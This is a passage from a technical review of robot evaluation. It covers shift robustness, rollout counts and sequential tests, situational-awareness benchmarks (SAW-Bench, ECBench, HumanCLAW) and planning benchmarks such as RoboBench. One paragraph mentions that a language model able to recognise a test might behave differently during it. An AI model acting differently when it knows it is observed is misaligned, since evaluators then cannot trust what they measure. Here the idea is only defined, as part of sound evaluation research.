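The robot lost 18.8 points with the camera turned by up to six degrees and 13.8 with it turned by up to ten. Dimming the light had no clear effect at any level. Results for single chores were even less regular. With the base moved, the robot lost 5, 20 and 5 points at successive levels when soaking the pan, while its loss when rinsing the sink grew steadily from 25 to 40 to 55.

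Much of this irregularity could be noise. The two camera results differ by four successes out of 80, and their intervals overlap almost entirely. Each chore has only 20 pairs per condition, so one episode changes the measured drop for that chore by 5 percentage points.

But a shift can also remove a failure. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), a study from the Toyota Research Institute, describes a test in which a simulated robot had to turn a cup upside down. In 89 of 200 rollouts without distribution shift, one policy stayed at its starting position until time ran out. This freezing did not occur under distribution shift. A tester therefore can't run only the strongest level of shift and assume that a policy that passes will also pass the milder levels.

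The results from RoboCasa-Shift apply to one policy on four chores in simulation. Wang and colleagues wanted to include other VLAs, but SmolVLA had only one clean success in 40 attempts and a version of π0 had only two, too few to measure the effect of a shift. Because of the screening, the drops describe only chores that GR00T had trained on and did fairly well. A chore that it can barely do might be far more fragile, or might fail for unrelated reasons.

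### How many rollouts are enough

A success rate from a finite number of rollouts is an estimate of the robot's true success rate. NVIDIA, which develops GR00T, gives an example using the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval. If a robot succeeds in 63 of 70 rollouts, its observed rate is 90%, and the 95% interval runs from 80.5% to 95.9%. The lower end is the true rate at which 63 or more successes would have a 2.5% probability, and the upper end is the true rate at which 63 or fewer would. With 1,030 rollouts and the same observed rate, the interval narrows to between 88.0% and 91.8%.

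Even a robot that succeeds in 20 out of 20 trials may have a true success rate as low as 83.2%, according to *Physical AI*. With ten rollouts per task, a common number in simulated benchmarks, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. *RoboLab* (2026), which describes a simulated benchmark with ten rollouts per task, recommends at least 100 for conclusions about single tasks, which reduces the margin to about 10 points.

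Comparisons require more. To tell a success rate of 60% from one of 70%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a tester needs about 356 independent rollouts in each group, as *Physical AI* calculates. Pairing reduces this number by an amount that depends on how many pairs change. If q is the share of changed pairs and δ the true drop, a standard approximation for the number of pairs is

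$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{q} + 0.84\sqrt{q - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

With q = 0.3, detecting a drop of 10 points takes about 234 pairs. A drop of 20 points takes 57, the same figure given in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands and their evaluation. Smaller drops need many more pairs because δ² is in the denominator. Arkhangelskiy (2026) estimates in *PhAIL* that a difference of 5 points requires 600 to 1,500 pairs. In RoboCasa-Shift, 80 pairs were roughly enough to detect a drop as large as the one at camera level 2, but far too few to rule out a loss of 5 points from dimmer light.

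A score averaged over many tasks can still be imprecise if each task is run only a few times. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) reports a benchmark score of 34.59 from 54 task variants with 50 rollouts each. Repeated random samples of six of those rollouts per variant, 324 per sample, mostly gave scores between 30.65 and 38.51. Two teams that each ran six rollouts per variant on the same model could therefore report scores several points apart.

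Published comparisons often fall short of these numbers. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) checked claims of a new best score on five standard benchmarks. On LIBERO, the published averages were enough to prove statistical significance for only 19.8% of the claimed improvements. The rest could still be real, because averages don't show which episodes changed, and the same two averages can occur whether or not the paired difference is significant. If researchers published the outcome of every episode, anyone could run the paired test.

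### Comparing with few physical trials

Most of these numbers are out of reach on real robots because resets are manual. Arkhangelskiy reviewed 13 recent VLA papers and found that they typically ran 10 to 20 rollouts per condition and that none reported confidence intervals or paired tests.

The TRI LBM Team used 50 physical rollouts and 200 simulated ones per task, policy and condition. To keep the physical comparisons fair, they grouped the rollouts into bundles. For each bundle, an operator set up a starting scene by matching the live camera image to a stored picture, then ran every policy from that scene in random order, without knowing which policy was running. Any change in daylight during the afternoon therefore affected all the policies about equally. This is as close as a physical test can come to paired rollouts, because objects can't be returned to exactly the same positions.

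When the difference is very large, a paired test can detect it with far fewer trials. *SuperSuit* (2026) compared two ways of encoding a robot's movements, using 20 physical attempts for each on matched scenes. One succeeded 7 or 8 times, depending on which saved version of the policy was used, and the other succeeded once or never. The difference was significant each time under McNemar's test, even after a correction for multiple tests. The paper also reports the best of three saved versions for each condition, and warns that this choice biases the success rates upward.

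Running 20 more trials after an unclear result and then repeating an ordinary significance test is a form of p-hacking, because each extra test raises the risk of a false positive. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test called STEP that allows repeated checks. The tester sets the acceptable risk of a false positive and the maximum number of trials beforehand. After each pair of trials, the tester compares the running totals of successes with thresholds to decide whether to stop and declare a winner or continue. The thresholds keep the total risk across all checks within the limit. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. It can also compare the same policy in two environments, so it applies directly to distribution shifts.

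STEP accepts only success or failure. A later method, N-SCORE, by Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, also accepts partial credit. It keeps a running measure of evidence X that starts at 1 and changes after each pair of trials:

$$X_{n+1} = \left(1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\right)X_n$$

Here r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>0</sub> are the scores of the new policy and the old one, between 0 and 1, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the method sets before each trial. The tester declares the new policy better once X reaches 20. If the new policy is not better, X does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. With ξ at 0.5, X would take eight trials to reach 20 if the new policy scored 1 and the old one 0 in every trial, and 17 trials if the new policy led by 0.4 in every trial.

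Snyder, Badithela and colleagues replayed the TRI team's recorded physical trials through both methods. The fixed plan had used 500 trials on five tasks. STEP would have stopped after 376, and N-SCORE with partial credit after 286. On the apple-slicing task, the comparison was still inconclusive after 50 trials per policy when only success or failure was scored, but with partial credit it was conclusive after 29. Both methods assume that trials are independent draws from the same conditions, which is not true if, for example, a gripper wears out during the week.

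Simulation can also make limited physical testing more informative. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) adds many simulated trials to a few physical ones, with the aim of a narrower confidence interval that still holds for the real robot.

### Choosing what to score

Partial credit separates policies after fewer attempts because it records more about each one. In the TRI study, a pretrained and fine-tuned policy did significantly better than a policy trained on one task in two of five difficult real tasks when measured by success rate, and in four of five when measured by the share of milestones completed. Partial credit is sensible when nearly every attempt fails, but it doesn't show whether the robot finishes the task. A robot that always rinses the mug but leaves it on the counter may earn most of the credit, even though its owner still has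 to put the mug away. Partial credit is also harder to judge. When a second group of reviewers checked about a quarter of the TRI team's physical rollouts, they disagreed with 2.3% of the success labels and 6.3% of the answers about individual steps and mistakes.

A simple success label can also hide a mistake. NVIDIA describes a robot that had to put all the plastic bottles in a bin. The robot did this but also threw in an orange, and the attempt still met the formal criterion for success.

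A success rate also leaves out speed. Arkhangelskiy records how long a robot takes to move each object between bins and counts an unrecoverable failure as an infinite time. These times show both how often the robot succeeds and how fast it is. The best of four VLAs was about seven times slower than a person operating the same arm. One model, ACT, ranked third by average time but first by its chance of beating the human on a single object. With 25 or 30 rollouts per object, a statistical test on the full distribution of times distinguished some close pairs of models, but such a test can show that two models differ without showing which is better.

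A tester who has measured several shifts must also decide how to combine the results. *RoboSeed* reports an average success rate of 80.03% for one VLA over the 10,030 variants of LIBERO tasks in LIBERO-Plus. The rate was 94.92% under changed lighting and 60.77% when the robot's starting position changed, so a benchmark with more lighting variants would have produced a higher average for the same robot. In RoboCasa-Shift, the success rate averages 55% over all twelve shifts but is zero under strong blur. The blur result is more useful than the average for a robot whose lens steams up over a hot sink.

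When a test covers many conditions with few rollouts each, the lowest score is usually low partly because of bad luck. A tester should rerun the lowest-scoring condition with fresh scenes before quoting its result.

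## Situational awareness: what it means for a robot and how it is tested

Situational awareness means perceiving what is relevant in the surroundings, understanding what it means for the task, and foreseeing what comes next. The term comes from research on pilots and other people who operate fast-changing systems. Mica Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) divides it into three levels, all of which apply to the mug task:

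- Perception (level 1) is picking up the relevant facts. There is a mug behind the kettle, it has brown liquid in it, and the tap is running.
- Comprehension (level 2) is working out what those facts mean for the goal. The brown liquid is old coffee, so the mug isn't ready to rinse. Noticing that the mug has just slipped out of the gripper also belongs here.
- Projection (level 3) is foreseeing how the situation will develop. A full mug under a running tap will overflow within seconds, and an arm that swings left will hit the kettle.

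Each level depends on the ones before it, since a robot that does not detect the liquid cannot conclude that the mug is full. Endsley separates all three levels from the decision that follows, so awareness includes foreseeing that the mug will overflow, but choosing to empty it first is part of planning.

### Three uses of the term

In work on remote-controlled robots, "situational awareness" often refers to the human operator's awareness. An operator steering a robot through the mug chore sees only what the cameras show, and may not realise that the robot's elbow is about to knock over a glass. A wider camera view would help the operator without making the robot better at working alone.

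A robot's situational awareness covers its surroundings and its body. It includes knowing where a mug is, where the robot's arms are, and whether its gripper is touching anything.

In AI safety, "situational awareness" usually means a language model's knowledge that it is a language model, and in particular its ability to tell a test from real use. This matters because a model that recognises a test might behave differently during it. Such knowledge is largely independent of awareness of physical surroundings. A model could correctly report that it is an AI system in a simulated kitchen and still overlook the mug behind the kettle.

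### Freezing the task to ask questions

Endsley also developed a well-known method for measuring awareness in people, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Analysts work out what an operator needs to know and write questions at all three levels. For example, a pilot flies a simulator until it freezes without warning and the displays go blank. The pilot answers from memory where the nearest aircraft is, whether it is a threat, and where it will be in a minute. The flight then resumes, and analysts check the answers against the simulator's records.

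The displays go blank so that the pilot can't look up the answers, since the test measures what the pilot already knew. A common worry about SAGAT is that pilots learn from the questions what to watch for afterwards. Testing a robot in simulation avoids this problem because a program can copy the entire state of a rollout, put the questions to the model in the copy, and let the original continue undisturbed.

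The blank screen is harder to reproduce. If the latest camera image is still in the input, a VLM may not process the coffee until it is asked "Is the mug full?" A correct answer then shows that the model can detect the coffee when prompted, but not that the coffee affected the model before the question. The tester could remove the image, but that would be an unfair test of a system that always has a current image when it works.

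A VLA that outputs only motions is even harder to question. Researchers can train a small extra network to predict from the VLA's internal activity whether the mug is full. If the network predicts this accurately, the policy contains the information but may not use it.

Most question-based tests for robots are simpler than SAGAT. The model receives a recorded video or a single image, answers questions about it, and never acts.

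### Where the camera is and how it has moved

*SAW-Bench* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can track the position and movement of a person wearing a camera. It has 2,071 multiple-choice questions about 786 first-person videos, which the researchers recorded indoors and outdoors with camera glasses. Gemini 3 Flash did best of the 23 models tested. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

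| What the question is about | People | Gemini 3 Flash | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the wearer is standing | 94.0 | 48.5 | 34.0 |
| How the start and end positions relate | 89.4 | 41.1 | 25.9 |
| The shape of the route | 97.6 | 64.8 | 21.4 |
| The movements that lead back to the start | 93.0 | 61.6 | 27.5 |
| What changed between two clips of a scene | 88.5 | 66.0 | 28.0 |
| Whether an action is physically possible | 79.0 | 71.0 | 56.2 |
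| All questions | 91.6 | 53.9 | 27.5 |

The overall gap of 37.7 points depends partly on the mix of questions. Questions about start and end positions make up 40% of the total and show the largest gap. If all six tasks counted equally, the gap would be about 31 points. The human scores come from only two graduate students, who had the full videos and unlimited time, while most models received two frames per second.

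Models often mistook a turn of the head for a change of direction. In videos where the wearer walked straight while looking left and right, Gemini 3 Flash classified 60% of the walks as zigzags. A robot that turns its head camera from the sink to the cupboard could cause the same confusion. But most robots can measure the angle of their own neck, so a harness could give the model this information, which the glasses did not provide.

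Accuracy also fell as the number of turns increased. On questions about start and end positions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 73% for straight routes, 71% for routes with one turn and 41% for routes with two. People scored 100%, 97% and 90%. The open model Qwen3-VL 235B scored 90% on straight routes but 9% on routes with one turn, which suggests it tended to choose the answer that fits a straight route rather than track its position.

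GPT-5.2 answered 31.3% of the questions correctly without any video, and giving it a written caption of the video did not change that score. Captions evidently leave out most of what these questions require. A harness that gives its language model only a text summary of the kitchen may leave out the same kind of information.

The videos in SAW-Bench are new and unlikely to be in any model's training data. However, the benchmark has no matching set of familiar videos, so it cannot show how much a distribution shift lowers a model's success. The 37.7 points are the gap between people and a model. The head-turning videos come closest to a controlled perturbation, since the path stays straight and only the head movement changes.

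*ECBench* (Dang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) includes similar questions about the robot itself. Its 4,324 questions cover 386 indoor videos, some of which come from simulated robots that pause as they search a home. The questions about the robot concern its earlier route, its distance from an object, or what it would see after moving. GPT-4o, the best model in the comparison, scored 49.0 out of 100 on these and 59.7 on questions about the scene. People scored 93.2 and 97.5.

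The difference looks larger after subtracting what GPT-4o scored without the video. With only guesswork and common sense, it got 33.1 on the robot questions and 25.3 on the scene questions, so the video added 16 points for the robot and 34 for the scene. The models date from 2024, so the scores are a historical baseline, but the newer models in SAW-Bench still had trouble with the observer's own position and route.

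### Changes in the scene and exceptions to common sense

A robot that looks away from a mug to open a cupboard has to keep track of the mug while it is out of view. To test this kind of memory, Li and colleagues joined two clips of the same place, one from before they changed something and one from after. Models often treated an object outside the camera's view as absent, and reported that it had appeared when the camera had only turned toward it.

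ECBench has 248 questions about changes, many of which happen while the robot is facing elsewhere. GPT-4o scored 22.7 on them when given 32 frames of each video, compared with 94.6 for people. With only eight frames it scored slightly higher (24.5), so a shortage of frames was probably not the main problem.

Dang and colleagues also filmed scenes that contradict common sense, such as a toothbrush next to a stove. A model that relies on what kitchens usually contain will answer that the toothbrush is by the sink. GPT-4o scored 57.0 on questions about these scenes, and people scored 96.9. When the question was faulty, for instance because it referred to an object that was not there, GPT-4o scored only 7.7 and people 82.7. The equivalent in the mug chore would be asking the robot to rinse "the blue mug" in a kitchen that has only white ones.

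The odd scenes deliberately depart from typical training images. But the benchmark has no ordinary versions of these scenes, with the toothbrush by the sink, so it is unclear how many of the errors come from the contradiction and how many from the difficulty of finding a toothbrush in a video. Much of the remaining material comes from public collections of indoor scans, which may have been in a model's training data.

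### Poor light, glass and clutter

A clean change of conditions requires the same question about the same scene before and after the change. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStressBench*, provide this for part of their benchmark. They treat an image I as the product of four physical factors,

$$I = \mathcal{F}(M, V, L, G)$$

where M is the material of the surfaces, V the viewpoint, L the lighting and G the geometry, meaning the shapes and arrangement of the objects. A "stress" is a realistic state of one factor that makes the relevant evidence harder to see and leaves the meaning of the scene unchanged. A glass mug is a material stress, and a kettle in front of the mug is a geometry stress. The benchmark has about 7,200 examples of 16 types of stress.

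Wu and colleagues made some of the examples by editing ordinary images to add a stress. The next table gives the percentage accuracy of five families of open models on the original and edited images.

| Model family | Drop in points | Original images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 24.1 | 64.3 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 16.8 | 53.5 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 15.5 | 51.0 | 35.5 |
| Molmo2 | 0.7 | 12.2 | 11.5 |
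| InternVL3.5 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 9.9 |

InternVL3.5's and Molmo2's scores barely fell on the edited images, but only because both models had already failed on about nine out of ten original images. Qwen3.6's score fell the most but was still the highest on the edited images. These pairs of original and edited images are evidence of a shift's effect, although an image editor may also change details that it should have left alone.

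The rest of the benchmark has no such pairs. GPT-5.5 scored 65.9% on images with a patch of glare and 21.8% on images of stacked objects, but the questions also differ between those groups. Stacking may hurt perception, or the questions about stacks may be harder. The scoring method also lowers some results. When a task requires the model to draw a box around an object, one part of the score counts only boxes that overlap at least 95% with the correct one, although a robot could pick up a mug with a much rougher box.

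All models also had to answer within 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. This limit may have hurt models that do better when they can reason at length, so the overall scores of 46.2% for GPT-5.5 and 44.8% for Gemini 3.1 may understate what they can do.

Wu and colleagues also tried a remedy in which one model identifies the stress, an image editor corrects it, for example by brightening a dark picture, and a VLM then answers from both versions. This raised the accuracy of a small Qwen model from 43.2% to 49.0%. The editor received no new images of the kitchen, so the gain came either from evidence already in the original image or from plausible guesses. Such guesses are risky for a robot, because if the editor paints in a likely handle behind the kettle, the gripper could reach for a handle that isn't there.

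### Questions made for one particular home

A robot's owner cares more about whether it understands their own kitchen than whether it understands kitchens in general. *Automatic Cognitive Task Generation for In-Situ Evaluation of Embodied Agents* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes TEA, a system that generates test tasks in a home that has none yet. A simulated agent first moves around at random while the system records images, positions and object labels. The system turns these records into tasks, and the agent carries out some of them, which produces new records for more tasks.

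The system also makes new tasks out of old ones. It describes each task by what the agent starts with and what it must add. For example, if a task requires a box around a mug and the label "mug", the system can drop the box, which leaves a simpler classification task. Two rounds in ten simulated homes produced 87,876 tasks. He and colleagues tested eight models and seven people on a sample of 848.

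The models did worst on object classification, which sounds like the easiest task. People were right 74% of the time, the best model (o3) 42%, and Claude Opus 4 only 5%. Since people also missed about a quarter, some labels in the simulator may be ambiguous. When asked whether an object was in the agent's view, people scored 62% and the best model 50%. However, o3 did better than people at describing how two objects relate, scoring 94% to their 89%.

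TEA tests models in places nobody had prepared tasks for, but it does not compare their scores there with their scores in familiar places. He et al. note that the same models excel on public benchmarks. Those benchmarks contain different questions, so the difference in scores doesn't show that unfamiliar surroundings caused the low scores on TEA. An owner who only wants to know whether a model can recognise the objects in one kitchen doesn't need a comparison with familiar places.

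### Awareness in action

None of these questions requires the model to act on its answer. Planning tests such as Butter-Bench and RoboBench, and the memory tasks in RoboDojo, also depend on awareness, but their scores don't separate it from other abilities. *HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) requires a VLM to act on what it perceives, while preventing clumsy movement from affecting the result.

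The VLM controls a simulated human body and receives an instruction such as "find a couch, go to it and sit on it". Every half second it receives the view from the body's head and a text record of its recent steps. It describes what is visible, estimates distances, and chooses one of eight skills, such as walking a certain distance, turning by a certain angle, sitting or stopping. A separate program turns the choice into smooth motion. Walls block the body and furniture can get in its way, but the body never loses its balance. The motion program carries out the command to sit, so if the body sits down next to the couch, the VLM's decision was wrong.

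Siyao and colleagues ran nine VLMs through 1,218 episodes in 41 simulated houses. They scored each stage in two ways, first on the physical facts alone and then on whether the model's reports or choices also fitted those facts. The table gives the percentages for four of the models.

| Model | Target in view | In view and reported | Body within 20 cm | Within 20 cm and stopped | Touched the seat while sitting | On the seat at the final stop |
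|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 | 69.9 | 64.9 | 44.7 | 42.4 | 21.4 | 16.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 67.7 | 58.1 | 35.6 | 28.7 | 17.9 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.2 | 55.1 | 27.7 | 13.9 | 9.7 | 3.4 |
| Claude-4.8 | 55.7 | 32.6 | 13.5 | 8.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

The best model, Gemini-3.1, found the target in 64.9% of all 1,218 episodes and reached it in 42.4%, including episodes with a television or a potted plant as the target. It sat on the target in 16.8% of the 597 episodes with a bed, couch or toilet as the target.

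GPT-5.5's body came within 20 cm of the target in 27.7% of episodes, but the model also stopped there in only about half of those. Some of these approaches may have been accidental, for example when the body passes close to a sofa on its way elsewhere. Across all nine models, there were 3,706 episodes in which the model found the target but failed to stop at it. In 20% of these, the body arrived but the model kept issuing commands to move. In another 14%, the body was stuck against an obstacle while the commands continued, and in 30% the model stopped too far away.

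The models reached a seat and stopped in 726 episodes but failed to sit on it in 513 of them. In 58% of these failures, the body sat down where there was no surface. In 14% it landed on the wrong object or the floor, and in 9% it touched the seat and then moved off. In the remaining 19%, the model never gave the command to sit.

Siyao and colleagues conclude that recognising the target is not the bottleneck, and that the models lack "embodied self-awareness", a running estimate of where their body is and what it has just done. The claim about recognition holds for the strongest models, whose reports fall only five to ten points short of what was in view, but not for Claude-4.8, which failed to report the target in about four out of ten episodes where it was visible.

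The models received no signal from the joints and no sense of touch, so they had to infer the body's position from the camera alone. Siyao and colleagues acknowledge that the missing signals may have caused the failures. Running the same episodes again with an added line of text, such as "left shin in contact", would help test this. Physical robots usually measure their joint angles, so these failure rates may not carry over to them.

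HumanCLAW tests general-purpose models in houses from a public dataset, with a body they had not been trained to control. It does not compare this with a familiar role, so the results show how well the models perform zero-shot but not how much performance they lose to distribution shift.

### From right answers to awareness

Suppose a VLM answers nearly every question about a kitchen correctly. To conclude that a robot with this VLM will be aware of its situation at work, we must also assume that the model got its answers from the scene and that it uses the same information when it chooses actions.

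The first premise can fail because some answers are easy to guess. In TEA, models had to count the objects visible in mirrors, and all eight scored between 87% and 98%. Most scenes had no mirror, so "zero" was often correct. Testers can estimate how often guessing works by asking the same questions without images, as Li and colleagues and Dang and colleagues did.

The second premise fails for the robot that answers "full" when asked about the mug and then holds it upright under the tap. Something similar happened when He and colleagues had two models search for objects in the simulated homes. The model o1 often moved away from a target it had already spotted and succeeded in only 38% of the tasks. GPT-4o seldom did this and succeeded in 62%, even though o1 is built for longer reasoning.

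An experiment in HumanCLAW also suggests that models can extract information they do not use by default. Before certain skills run, the harness prompts the model with a narrow question about the current view, such as whether the body has arrived before it stops. On 100 episodes with Gemma-4-31B, removing these checks cut the rate of reaching the target from 27% to 2%, while the rate of finding it fell only from 58% to 51%. The image contained evidence of distance in both cases, but this evidence affected the choice of action much more when the model was asked about it separately.

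A robot can also act correctly but answer questions badly. A VLA may pour out the coffee every time but be unable to say that the mug was full. Even people can give wrong answers about a room they see well. They scored only 83% on the mirror questions, and reported that they often overlooked the words "in the mirror" and counted the real objects.

Judging awareness by behaviour alone easily leads to circular explanations, as John Flach warned in *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution* (1995). An investigator says that a pilot made an error because he had lost situational awareness, but the only evidence for the loss is the error. One of the failure labels in HumanCLAW has this weakness. A program marks the body as "unaware jammed" if the model issues at least eight movement commands in a row while the body hardly moves. The lack of awareness is an interpretation, because the model may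 have missed the obstacle, or it may have detected a chair and kept pushing to get it out of the way.

A tester can avoid the circular reasoning by changing one fact and recording both the robot's answer and its action. In the mug task, the tester runs paired rollouts, one with an empty mug and one with a full mug. The tester asks the robot what is in the mug in a copy of each rollout, and notes whether it pours anything out before rinsing in the original.

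| Answer changes with the contents | Pouring changes with the contents | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | The robot detects the coffee and acts on it |
| yes | no | It can detect the coffee when asked, but does not act on it |
| no | yes | It acts on the coffee, but its answers do not reflect this |
| no | no | There is no sign that it detects the coffee |

The tester should check whether the robot pours, rather than whether its movements differ, and should run more than one pair. If the robot's answer changes but its pouring doesn't, the cause may be in planning, because the robot may have detected the coffee but judged it harmless.

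### Projection is the least tested level

These benchmarks test projection the least of Endsley's three levels. RoboStressBench and TEA mostly concern what is in an image and where it is. ECBench's questions about change concern changes that have already happened.

The same benchmark does have questions about the future, such as what the robot would see after a certain movement. GPT-4o scored 50.2 on these, slightly better than its 44.4 on questions about the robot's present direction and distance. However, the scenes are static, so only the robot moves. The questions in SAW-Bench about whether an action is possible also require some foresight, but random guessing gets 56% of them right. *EgoPass-Bench* (2026), which cites Endsley's theory, tests the ability to spot objects that may affect the path of a person wearing a camera. This is closer to projection, because an object may matter only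 because of where the person is about to go.

Sitting down in HumanCLAW requires projection. The body has to turn its back to the seat, so the model must predict where the hips will land on a surface that the camera no longer shows. The 58% of failures with no surface underneath may therefore be failures of projection. They could equally be failures of perception, if the model misjudged the distance one step earlier, and the label is the same in both cases.

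None of these tests measures whether a robot can predict what will happen in the next few seconds if it does nothing. A tester could simulate a mug filling under a running tap, freeze the simulation when the water is a centimetre below the rim, and ask the model whether the mug will overflow within five seconds. Running a copy of the simulation for five more seconds with the robot idle would give the correct answer, if the simulator models water well enough. The tester could then resume the original simulation to see whether the robot moves the mug in time, but the clock would have to keep running while the model deliberates, which it does not in HexaShell's simulated tests.

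## Task planning when the scene or the request is unfamiliar

A robot that detects the coffee in the mug still needs a plan for dealing with it. A plan is a sequence of steps meant to lead from the current situation to the goal. Each step has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the robot can carry it out, and effects, the facts it changes. To put the mug in the cupboard, for instance, the robot must be holding the mug and the door must be open. Afterwards the mug is on the shelf and the gripper is empty. A plan works if each step's preconditions hold when the robot gets to it and the goal holds at the end.

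A plan that seems sensible can still fail. "Pick up the mug, rinse it under the tap, open the cupboard, put the mug on the shelf, close the door" is a good plan in most kitchens. But if the mug is full of coffee, a precondition for rinsing is not met, and the robot will only dilute the coffee. If the cupboard is locked, the robot can't carry out the last three steps. Revision means changing the remaining steps after an observation contradicts the plan. The robot could add a step to pour out the coffee before rinsing the mug. If it finds the cupboard locked, it might ask for the key, or leave the clean mug on the counter and report the problem.

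### Three forms of planning test

In the simplest test, the model receives an instruction and the first camera image and writes the whole plan. This can show whether the model knows the steps and their order, but not whether it can revise them, because the test ends there. In another, a recording stops partway through a task and the model has to name the next step. In a closed-loop test, the model chooses a step, a simulator or a robot carries it out, and the model receives a new observation before choosing again.

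A padlock on the cupboard would be visible in the first image, so any of these tests could include it. A jammed door looks like any other door until the robot pulls the handle, so only a closed-loop test can show how the model deals with it.

*RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tests both whole plans and next steps, but without a feedback loop. Its 6,092 questions cover five dimensions: understanding instructions, perception, planning, affordances (where to grasp an object, how to move it and where to stand), and failure analysis. They include 1,973 questions on whole plans, 842 on next steps, and 1,192 yes-or-no questions on whether the robot has finished a step. The current version covers 18 VLMs, including several from 2026.

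Luo and colleagues also ran one model, GPT-5.4, without images. The table gives its scores out of 100 on tasks for a one-armed robot.

| Question | GPT-5.4 without images | GPT-5.4 with images | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the whole plan? | 83.5 | 85.6 | 72.5 |
| What is the next step? | 41.0 | 48.2 | 27.5 |
| Has the robot finished this step? | 52.9 | 67.9 | 71.4 |

The images raised scores by 2 points for whole plans, 7 for next steps and 15 for judging whether a step was finished. The three scales differ, so the gains are not strictly comparable, but their order makes sense. Someone who has rinsed many mugs can plan how to rinse another without seeing it, but has to look to tell whether it is clean. The low scores on next steps, even for people, probably reflect the scoring, because several next steps are often reasonable and the answer key contains only one.

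### Plausible plans and how to score them

RoboBench uses a second VLM as a judge of whole plans. For each task, human annotators prepared a reference plan in the form of a graph, in which arrows show which steps must come before which others. This allows for harmless changes of order, such as opening the cupboard before rinsing the mug. The judge counts how many reference steps appear in the model's plan with the same skill, object and details. It then goes through the plan in a simulated execution, starting from the first image. At each step it checks the preconditions, updates its description of the scene, and notes which required states the plan has reached. The score, from 0 to 1, is

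$$\frac{1}{20}\left(\left\lfloor 10 \cdot \frac{\text{steps matched}}{\text{steps in the reference}} \right\rfloor + \left\lfloor 10 \cdot \frac{\text{states reached}}{\text{states required}} \right\rfloor\right)$$

where the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose the reference plan for a full mug has eight steps, including pouring out the coffee, and four required states: the mug is empty, it is rinsed, it is on the shelf, and the door is closed. A plan that leaves out the pouring matches seven of the eight steps, which gives 8 points. In the simulated execution, it puts a mug of watery coffee in the cupboard, so it reaches only the last two states, which gives 5 points. The plan still scores 13/20, or 65 out of 100.

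A common objection to scoring written plans is that a model can earn most of the points with a plausible plan that ignores the scene. GPT-5.4's results support this. Across all planning questions that required a whole plan, it scored 73.7 without images and 70.9 with them. People scored 54.5 with images, so the human score is not an upper bound here, although Luo and colleagues describe it as one. People may well have lost points because the steps in their plans, though sensible, did not match the reference exactly.

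Luo and colleagues reply that language alone is not enough for their benchmark, because GPT-5.4 without images scored only 27.1 on perception and 25.6 on affordances. That is convincing for those multiple-choice questions, but not for the whole plans. A better defence would be that a plan written without images can still be correct, because the usual plan works when the instruction names the objects and the kitchen is ordinary. But to distinguish a model that checks the scene from one that doesn't, the tester needs kitchens in which the usual plan fails.

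The simulated execution was meant to make the scores depend on more than wording. The scores correlated with human ratings at 0.83, compared with 0.73 when a language model simply rates the plan. Four different judge models also gave similar scores. However, the judge works from one image and the reference plan, so if both it and the annotators miss a padlock, it will pass a plan to open the locked door.

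### Missing what the request leaves unsaid

The most controlled comparison in RoboBench changes the wording of the instruction but keeps the image and the reference plan the same. Luo and colleagues took explicit instructions, such as "retrieve a drink", and had a model write implicit versions, such as "I'm thirsty", which people then checked. The next table gives the scores for whole plans.

| | Explicit instruction | Implicit instruction | Change |
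|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.9 | 61.4 | −18.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.9 | 61.5 | −12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 with images | 74.6 | 50.8 | −23.8 |
| GPT-5.4 without images | 74.9 | 38.5 | −36.3 |
| People | 59.9 | 61.1 | +1.2 |

Giving GPT-5.4 images made no difference to its score when the instructions were explicit, but raised it by 12 points when they were implicit. Seeing which drinks are on the table helps in working out what a thirsty person wants. The implicit questions therefore test planning for a particular scene better than the explicit ones do.

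Ambiguity doesn't seem to explain the models' lower scores on implicit requests. A thirsty person could want water or juice, and the reference contains only one of them, but that should have lowered people's scores too, and it didn't. Luo and colleagues also prompted three models to infer the person's intention before planning, and their scores on 61 questions changed by +1.6, 0.0 and −3.1 points. They conclude that the models have a real weakness in inferring goals, which prompting does not fix. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but an improvement that closed most of the gap would probably have been noticeable.

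RoboBench also varies the robot's body, the objects and the viewpoint, but doesn't use matched tasks to compare them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.9 on plans for one-armed robots and 73.9 on plans for two-armed ones. Luo and colleagues attribute such gaps to training data in which one-armed robots dominate. Human scores fell further, from 72.5 to 41.9, so the two-armed tasks may just be harder to plan or grade.

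### Losing track and failing to revise

A simulator with fixed rules is a stronger answer to the plausibility objection than a VLM acting as the simulator. If the model orders the robot to open a locked cupboard, the door stays shut, even if the plan sounded sensible. *AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) tests planning in a closed loop with a simulator that has fixed rules. Its 108 tasks, of 12 types, are set in simulated kitchens, bathrooms and living rooms. One type, which involves drinking coffee from a mug, then washing the mug and putting it away, closely resembles the mug chore.

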